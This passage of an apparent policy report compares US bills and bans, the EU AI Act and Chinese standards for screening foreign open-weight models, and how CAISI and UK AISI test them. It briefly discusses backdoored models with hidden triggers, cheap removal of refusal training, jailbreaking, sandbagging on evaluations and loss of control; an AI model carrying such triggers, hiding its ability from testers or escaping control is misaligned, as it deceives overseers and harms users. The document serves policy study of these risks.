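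Other options target American hosts. One would bar American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Depending on the wording, that might miss hosts that download free weights and never deal with the developer. Making hosts liable for harm would cover them too. It might also lead to some capability testing, because a host that could face a large claim would want to know what its model can do.

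### Bills to exclude Chinese AI

Two bills in Congress would extend the federal ban from DeepSeek to Chinese AI in general. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in both chambers in June 2025, would have the procurement council identify AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries and would bar agencies from using them. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reports that the bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The research exception matters for screening because government testers have to run a foreign model to evaluate it.

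Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would ban federal agencies from using Chinese-developed models or any software that relies on them, New Jersey 101.5 reported in September 2026. The ban would therefore cover an American product built on Qwen. A narrower Senate bill covers only the DeepSeek app and successors from High Flyer, the firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That bill would not affect Moonshot or Alibaba.

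Hawley's January 2025 bill is much broader than any of these because it applies to private users. It would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and restrict exports to China and joint research with it.

Hawley's import ban has not become law. The two federal bills apparently haven't either, since the two House committee chairmen were still calling for a federal ban in November 2026. Any still pending will lapse in January, like the testing bills. Congress has passed at least one narrower measure, a December 2025 restriction on using DeepSeek in intelligence systems.

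### The debate in Washington

The administration has considered a wider ban more than once. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked the rules, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state-media article relaying reporting by Axios. Some opponents of regulation, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left the government.

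K3 revived the idea in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. A source told Axios that the real policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban and consisted of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar. According to The Decoder, he thought officials could create enough regulatory risk to make regulated businesses back away, but warned that scaring off the big cloud companies would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

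American technology companies disagreed about such rules, and their positions closely matched their commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pushed for restrictions on national-security grounds, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders against hackers. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended them publicly on 24 July. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. These interests don't show that either side is wrong about security, but they are a reason to seek evidence from people with no commercial stake.

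By August the administration had backed off and was focusing on making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited in September. The DeepSeek order fits that timing. It has the same date as Huang's post and became public about a month after the visit. The delay may have been diplomatic, though DHS has not explained it. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal.

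The next big rule, in November, concerned exports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new licence requirements for advanced chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power. The requirements could make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train their next models, but they do not stop Americans from using existing ones.

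### Restrictions on DeepSeek in other countries

Governments elsewhere acted against DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after its R1 model became popular. Their legal grounds varied:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under the European Union's data protection law after the company gave what it considered an inadequate account of its practices.
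- Taiwan's digital ministry told government bodies not to use DeepSeek, under rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity. It cited data leaving the island.
- South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers over data collection and possible leaks. The country's privacy regulator separately had new downloads of the app suspended until the company addressed breaches of privacy law.
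- Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products under the government's protective security policy, citing an unacceptable security risk.

### The evidence behind the bans

The reasons given for these restrictions don't include any finding that a model can help make a weapon, copy itself or escape control. The DHS order is mostly about data. The department objects to the servers in China and to the personal information that the service collects when users create accounts. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

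These are good reasons to keep government employees off DeepSeek's website, but weaker reasons to remove software that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server and sends nothing to China. To justify removing it, DHS has to rely mainly on its warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The sources Bot Mutiny found in the order's footnotes include a privacy policy, a congressional report and a security firm's analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in an app are not evidence of flaws in the weights.

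Virginia came slightly closer to addressing misuse when it banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the governor cited data access, unencrypted transmission, and studies showing that the model was vulnerable to jailbreaking. Vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which prompts get a model to answer requests it should refuse, is a weakness in safeguards rather than a dangerous capability.

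Distillation could also matter for catastrophic risk, because a copy might acquire some of a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Kratsios's complaint about K3, however, was that Moonshot had stolen American technology. Proof of theft would not show that K3 was dangerous, and a laboratory could build a dangerous model without stealing anything.

Hidden flaws are the best argument for considering a model's origin. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase, then write insecure code or leak information. Testers who don't know the phrase could easily miss this, so it makes sense for a defence ministry to care who trained its model. But this argument is about developers harming users. Biological and chemical weapons raise the different worry that a user will harm other people, and a procurement ban doesn't stop private users from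 downloading the model.

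## Conditions for offering a foreign model in the European Union and China

Foreign developers must meet certain conditions to offer an AI model to the public in the European Union or China, but neither the EU's AI Act nor China's main rules on generative AI exclude a model because of its developer's nationality. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons. China requires a check before launch, but mostly for political and other unwanted content in a model's answers.

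### When the AI Act applies to a foreign developer

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's key terms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

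According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Models with only about a billion parameters typically reach this compute threshold. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever in the world the company is based.

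A model is on the European Union market once it first becomes available there, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. Kimi K3's website, API and downloadable weights therefore all count. If Europeans could use K3 through the website or API on launch day, Moonshot's duties began then, before it posted the weights. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the Union.

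A European company that hosts K3 unchanged is not its provider, because it did not develop the model. A company that fine-tunes K3 becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission set this limit high so that most companies adapting a model would not take on a provider's duties. However, removing a model's refusal training takes far less computing than that, so a company could remove K3's, publish the result and still not count as a provider. Romney's 2024 bill in the US Senate had the opposite fault, since it could have treated even harmless fine-tuning as development.

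Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places the model on the market. This gives European officials someone in the EU to deal with, though a developer that ignores the rest of the Act can ignore this requirement too. Most of the American proposals include no similar arrangement.

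### The 10²⁵ threshold and the open-source exemption

The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes such capabilities in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the figure in Romney's bill. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Given its size, K3 very probably exceeds the threshold.

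Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The procedure for a developer has three steps:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice should usually arrive while the model is still in training.
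2. The developer can argue in the notice that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it accepts, the heavier duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a weak argument does not buy the developer any time.

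The Commission describes no waiting period after the notice, so a developer that has met its duties can release the model without official approval. The American proposals for reviews of 30 or 90 days would give officials more control at this stage.

Publishing the weights can exempt a developer from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must not charge for it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

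None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. It is debatable whether K3's own licence is free enough to qualify, but this makes no difference if K3 is above the threshold. The exemptions matter more for small models. A foreign laboratory can offer an exempt small model to Europeans without appointing a representative in the Union or testing it for weapons assistance, unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

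The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, but not to K3.

### Testing duties and the Code of Practice

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or help with something harmful. The provider must then reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. This protection is partly meant to prevent theft of the weights, but preventing theft achieves little if the developer plans to publish them.

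The Act leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the Code with Chinese rules. They list four systemic risks that need special attention under the Code:

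- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.
- Loss of control.
- Sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of human behaviour.

When enforcement began, the Commission also mentioned threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Code therefore covers help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons directly. It has no separate entry for nuclear disruption. An attack on a nuclear power station's computers would fall under cyberattacks, but a tester who thought of nuclear risk only as bomb design could easily overlook it. Self-replication also has no separate entry and fits best under loss of control, since a model with copies on many computers is hard to shut down. The Code also includes manipulation, which catastrophic-risk screening usually doesn't cover.

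A company that follows the Code writes a safety and security framework before placing its model on the market. The framework divides each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and the company must estimate when its models might go beyond the highest tier. The company also sets "trigger points" for further tests, such as a certain amount of training or a wider release. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

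These are tests of dangerous capability, so the EU's system is the existing law closest to the screening that American politicians have proposed. Its weakness is that the developer runs the tests and defines the tiers. A developer with a commercial reason to release a model might not test it thoroughly, and if the developer is foreign, the Commission would have few other sources of information unless it tested the model itself.

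### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot posted K3's weights. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main powers by article. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it if necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

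In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. The provider of a hosted model could comply by cutting off European users, but a recall would not reach downloaded copies.

The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and asked about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their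 training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and that the requests had also gone to Chinese firms. Arab48 says the replies concern safety and security. But if Mondaq is right about what the more than 30 companies were asked, the Chinese firms may only have had to explain where their training data came from, which is unrelated to weapons.

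The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell from these requests whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba has complied with the Act. Arab48 notes that a request does not establish that a company broke the rules. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as examples of the Code's signatories, and none of these is Chinese. A Chinese developer could comply with the Act without signing the Code, but it would have to explain its approach to the Commission.

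If the replies are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It could do this for K3 without Moonshot's cooperation, because the weights are public. It is less certain that the office has enough staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and told reporters that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment.

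Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the Act gives the EU enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. These legal tools look adequate as written, but the Commission has had them for only a few months, and the mildest is a request for documents.

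### Registration of AI services in China

China's binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. They have been in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only for their own work.

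Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Zhang and colleagues explain that the provider must register the model with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. China is stricter here than the EU, where a developer can launch without waiting for an official decision. To pass, the provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects business rules and individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

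China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the first technical requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under it, providers assess their own services and submit a report when they register. A more detailed national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is officially only a recommendation, but it exists partly to support registration, so a provider that ignored it would presumably have trouble registering. Its English translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

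A foreign service has to meet the same legal requirements. If it does not, Article 20 requires the Cyberspace Administration to have the relevant authority take "technical measures and other necessary measures", in PwC's translation. China already blocks many foreign websites, so it can act against a foreign chatbot even if the provider has no staff or property in the country.

The 2024 document also requires a company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model to choose a registered one. An unregistered American model therefore could not be used for a public chatbot in China, even if a Chinese company owned the chatbot and ran the model on its own servers. The 2025 standard does not repeat this rule, so it is unclear how strictly regulators still apply it.

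The main gap in China's rules concerns downloadable models. The 2025 standard defines a service provider as someone who offers AI through a chat window, a programming interface or something similar. A foreign laboratory that only posts weights online does not clearly fit that definition, whereas under the AI Act, offering a model for download is enough to place it on the market. China's export rules do not address this gap, since they control what leaves the country.

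### What the Chinese tests measure

The 2025 standard contains exact pass marks, which the AI Act does not. The test of a model's answers works as follows:

1. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk and updates them every month.
2. Evaluators pick at least 1,000 of the questions at random and read the model's answers. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions with software, such as keyword filters. In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
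3. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Evaluators try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

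Eight of the 31 risks concern content such as incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve are commercial violations or harms to individuals, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

None of the standard's categories specifically covers help with making a weapon. A question about nerve agents might come under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require evaluators to ask one. Even if they did, the pass mark applies to the answers as a whole, so a model that gave full instructions in reply to 50 questions about nerve agents could still pass if its other 950 answers were acceptable.

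The tests also measure what a model will write rather than what it can do. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens could pass by refusing every dangerous request, while a much weaker model could fail for a careless answer about Taiwan. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a downloadable model is safe, since users can remove the refusals.

Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, or hidden triggers, and deal with any they find. This requirement does address a worry that American officials have about Chinese models. Evaluators check that the provider has a method and keeps records, but the standard sets no minimum for how well the method must work.

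The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has come closer to testing dangerous capability. Zhang and colleagues describe its November 2025 report on fifteen code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family, two of which it rated high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. The report therefore addressed uplift, though for hacking, and it was research rather than a condition for registration.

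### Weapons knowledge and loss of control in Framework 2.0

Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously but have mostly addressed them in guidance. The 2024 document contains a warning that providers should be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for its use in creating malware or biological or chemical weapons. The warning has no test or pass mark attached, and it does not reappear in the 2025 standard.

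The fullest official discussion is in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released on 15 September 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, it includes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, loss of control means that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people. One concern is that the broad datasets used to train models may include basic nuclear knowledge, as the state newspaper China Daily notes. Another is that retrieval tools, which let a model look up documents while it answers, could help terrorists find what they need.

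The Framework calls for keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. For an open-weight model, this makes more sense than refusal training because a user cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. But a user could add some of that knowledge through further training or a retrieval tool, and a developer may find it hard to remove dangerous biology from the data without also removing useful biology.

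The Framework treats AI that escapes human control as a separate danger. It calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the aim is to guard against runaway risks to human survival. These controls suit a hosted system but not downloaded copies of a model.

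The Framework acknowledges that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones and that flaws in a base model can spread to its derivatives. In response, it calls for more careful assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this response unsatisfying, and their criticism is fair, especially since Chinese laboratories publish so many of the world's open-weight models.

The guidance could still become binding. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the Framework grades risks at five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, its scale and the system's level of intelligence. Ten days after the Framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. They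 also expect control of political content to remain the priority.

For now, tests for dangerous capabilities in China are largely voluntary. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's release. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control, and names tests for biology. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had promised to assess their models before release. But a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

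Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make catastrophic-risk evaluations compulsory. Until they do, a foreign government must either rely on what developers choose to disclose or run its own tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results.

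## How a government tests a model it did not build

Officials who want to test foreign models must first choose from hundreds of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, or about three a week, according to Arab48. The firm found published safety results for only 31 of those releases, and only nine had results published by launch day. SemiAnalysis cautioned that developers may test models without publishing the results, but officials can't use results they haven't seen to decide which models to test.

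### Triggers based on computing power

The EU's AI Act and Romney's 2024 bill both select models by the computing used to train them, which a developer can work out in advance. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each active weight takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so N can be far below the size a developer advertises.

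A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take roughly 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the heavier duties normally apply. Training the same model on about 33.4 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold, though it would hardly be more dangerous.

An outsider can usually find N, the number of parameters, in the files that come with an open-weight model, but only the developer knows D, the number of training tokens. For example, NVIDIA lists the training data size of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, as "Undisclosed". If officials knew only that the hypothetical model was trained on between 15 and 60 trillion tokens, their estimate would range from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and they could not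 tell whether the model was above the threshold.

Distillation causes a different problem, because the formula counts the computing used to train the new model but not the computing used to train the model it learned from. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than you would expect from its own training. But it may learn some skills less well than others. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at the hardest hacking tasks.

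Developers can also improve a model substantially after the main training run. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and credited all the gains to further training, mostly by trial and reward. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An estimate based on the original training run would be the same for both models. Gottheimer's bill handles this better because it requires a new review of any substantially modified version.

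### Triggers based on revenue, origin and ability

A company's revenue is easier to check than its training data, at least if the company is listed, but a revenue threshold would have missed Z.ai, the developer of the leading open-weight model. The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft both set the threshold at $500 million. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It has doubled every year since 2022 and would pass $500 million in 2028 at that pace. Anthropic's draft would also cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, but that is more than nine times Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

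A trigger based on origin would immediately select Z.ai and most of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted, including many that nobody has reason to fear. It would also miss derivatives that companies rename and build into other products, a problem that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China raised in a joint report (2026).

UK AISI selected models by ability when it compared open and closed models in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. Ability is the most sensible of the four triggers because it is what screening assesses, but officials need some measure of a model's ability before they can apply this trigger. They could run a few cheap tests on every large new model and reserve the full set for those that do well.

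Developers' own scores are a poor substitute for government testing. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI measured a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to present its model favourably. If a high score led to a government review, developers would instead have a reason to understate their results.

Officials who rank models by general ability could also overlook one that is mediocre at most things but good at designing proteins. Computing power is still useful as a backup, particularly before release, when they have no model to measure.

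### Getting the weights and running them

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API or another company's hosted version. It noted that tests through those services might give different results, especially for safeguards. Testers who measure a model's hacking ability also need to isolate the machines it runs on from other networks, because a model trying to break into a practice target could reach a real one.

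A large model can perform badly because someone has set it up wrongly. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and repeated two of the company's published tests to check that it got the same results. It also ran the model with its weights compressed from sixteen bits each to eight, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers.

Small testing choices affected the scores. Z.ai recommends a short prompt for mathematics that mainly specifies how the model should lay out its answer. When CAISI left this prompt out, scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent.

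### Bringing out a model's full ability

Testers call this work elicitation, and it matters more for hacking than for mathematics. A model that can only answer in text can't do much hacking, so testers connect it to software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. They also decide how long it may keep trying. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages for each task on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of its short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

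An attacker with a particular target could work on a model for months, adding tools or training it on examples. Neither institute went that far. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI acknowledged that it had made no special effort to get better results from the open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that failed a test might have passed if the testers had tried harder.

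Even the same test can give different scores. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. NIST lists 24 per cent for the same model in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, first published six days later. The difference hardly matters for a general comparison, but it would determine whether GLM-5.2 was admitted under a law that refused any model scoring above 22 per cent.

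### Testing with and without safeguards

A model that refuses a task can look unable to do it, so CAISI tested the closed American models without their filters for the GLM-5.2 report, as in the K3 assessment. It then tested some of them again with the filters on to see what help an ordinary customer could get.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the later model, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

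Refusals made little difference to the hacking results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not mention a crime. UK AISI also found that refusals had little effect on its tests.

Refusals would make a much bigger difference in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. When it refused, CAISI could not tell whether it could have answered correctly. A proper biological screening would also have to test a version with the refusals removed.

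### What the developer's cooperation adds

Developers can give testers access before release, supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, disclose what was in the training data, and explain how their own staff get the best results. Without this help, testers have to work out much of this themselves, and they may never find out some of it.

The K3 assessment came out before the model's weights did, but NIST explained that K3's hosting setup had limited testers to a few tests. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models.

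A government can test a model through the developer's API without the developer's cooperation. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes how the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on a DeepSeek model this way, without money, free computing or special access from the company. But a developer can read the prompts sent to its API, change the model during the test, or close the tester's account.

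Testers who hold a model's weights can keep their questions secret, repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, and train the model further to see what it could learn. They can also examine its internal workings. Some of the research by UK AISI's Model Transparency team requires access to weights. In these respects, a government can test a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than an American closed model whose developer offers only an API. It still has to watch for sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test.

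Testing can be quick. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The GLM-5.2 assessment was published a month after the model's weights were released, judging by the date NIST (2026) gives. The former official estimates that a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year.

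### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security. An early report, from September 2025, covered several DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI asked for help with hacking and online scams, one of the DeepSeek models gave it every time, whereas comparable American models almost always refused.

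For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine sets of tests, or benchmarks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them to suit a conclusion. Two had non-public questions, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

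p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and puts the models on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

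CAISI converted the score into a lag by finding when the best American models had reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The five subjects count equally toward the score, so hacking makes up only a fifth of it, and a model could get much better at hacking without raising its overall score much.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI also made a separate estimate for hacking. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The GLM-5.2 report includes these scores, in per cent:

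| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 | Not available | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated from a sample) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
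| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in mathematics, where every model scores too close to full marks for the test to separate them. They are much further behind in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A screener who looked only at the popular science and mathematics benchmarks would conclude there was hardly any gap.

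### UK AISI's tests of open-weight models

UK AISI tested only hacking, but in more depth. Its comparison used 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They ranged from 18 that a technically trained beginner could usually solve to eight that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

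The institute also uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must work out the rest of the attack itself, using up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model almost seven months older, but V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model seven months older than V4 Pro.

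UK AISI concluded from these results that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so the results show what a model could do to a small, badly protected company rather than to a bank.

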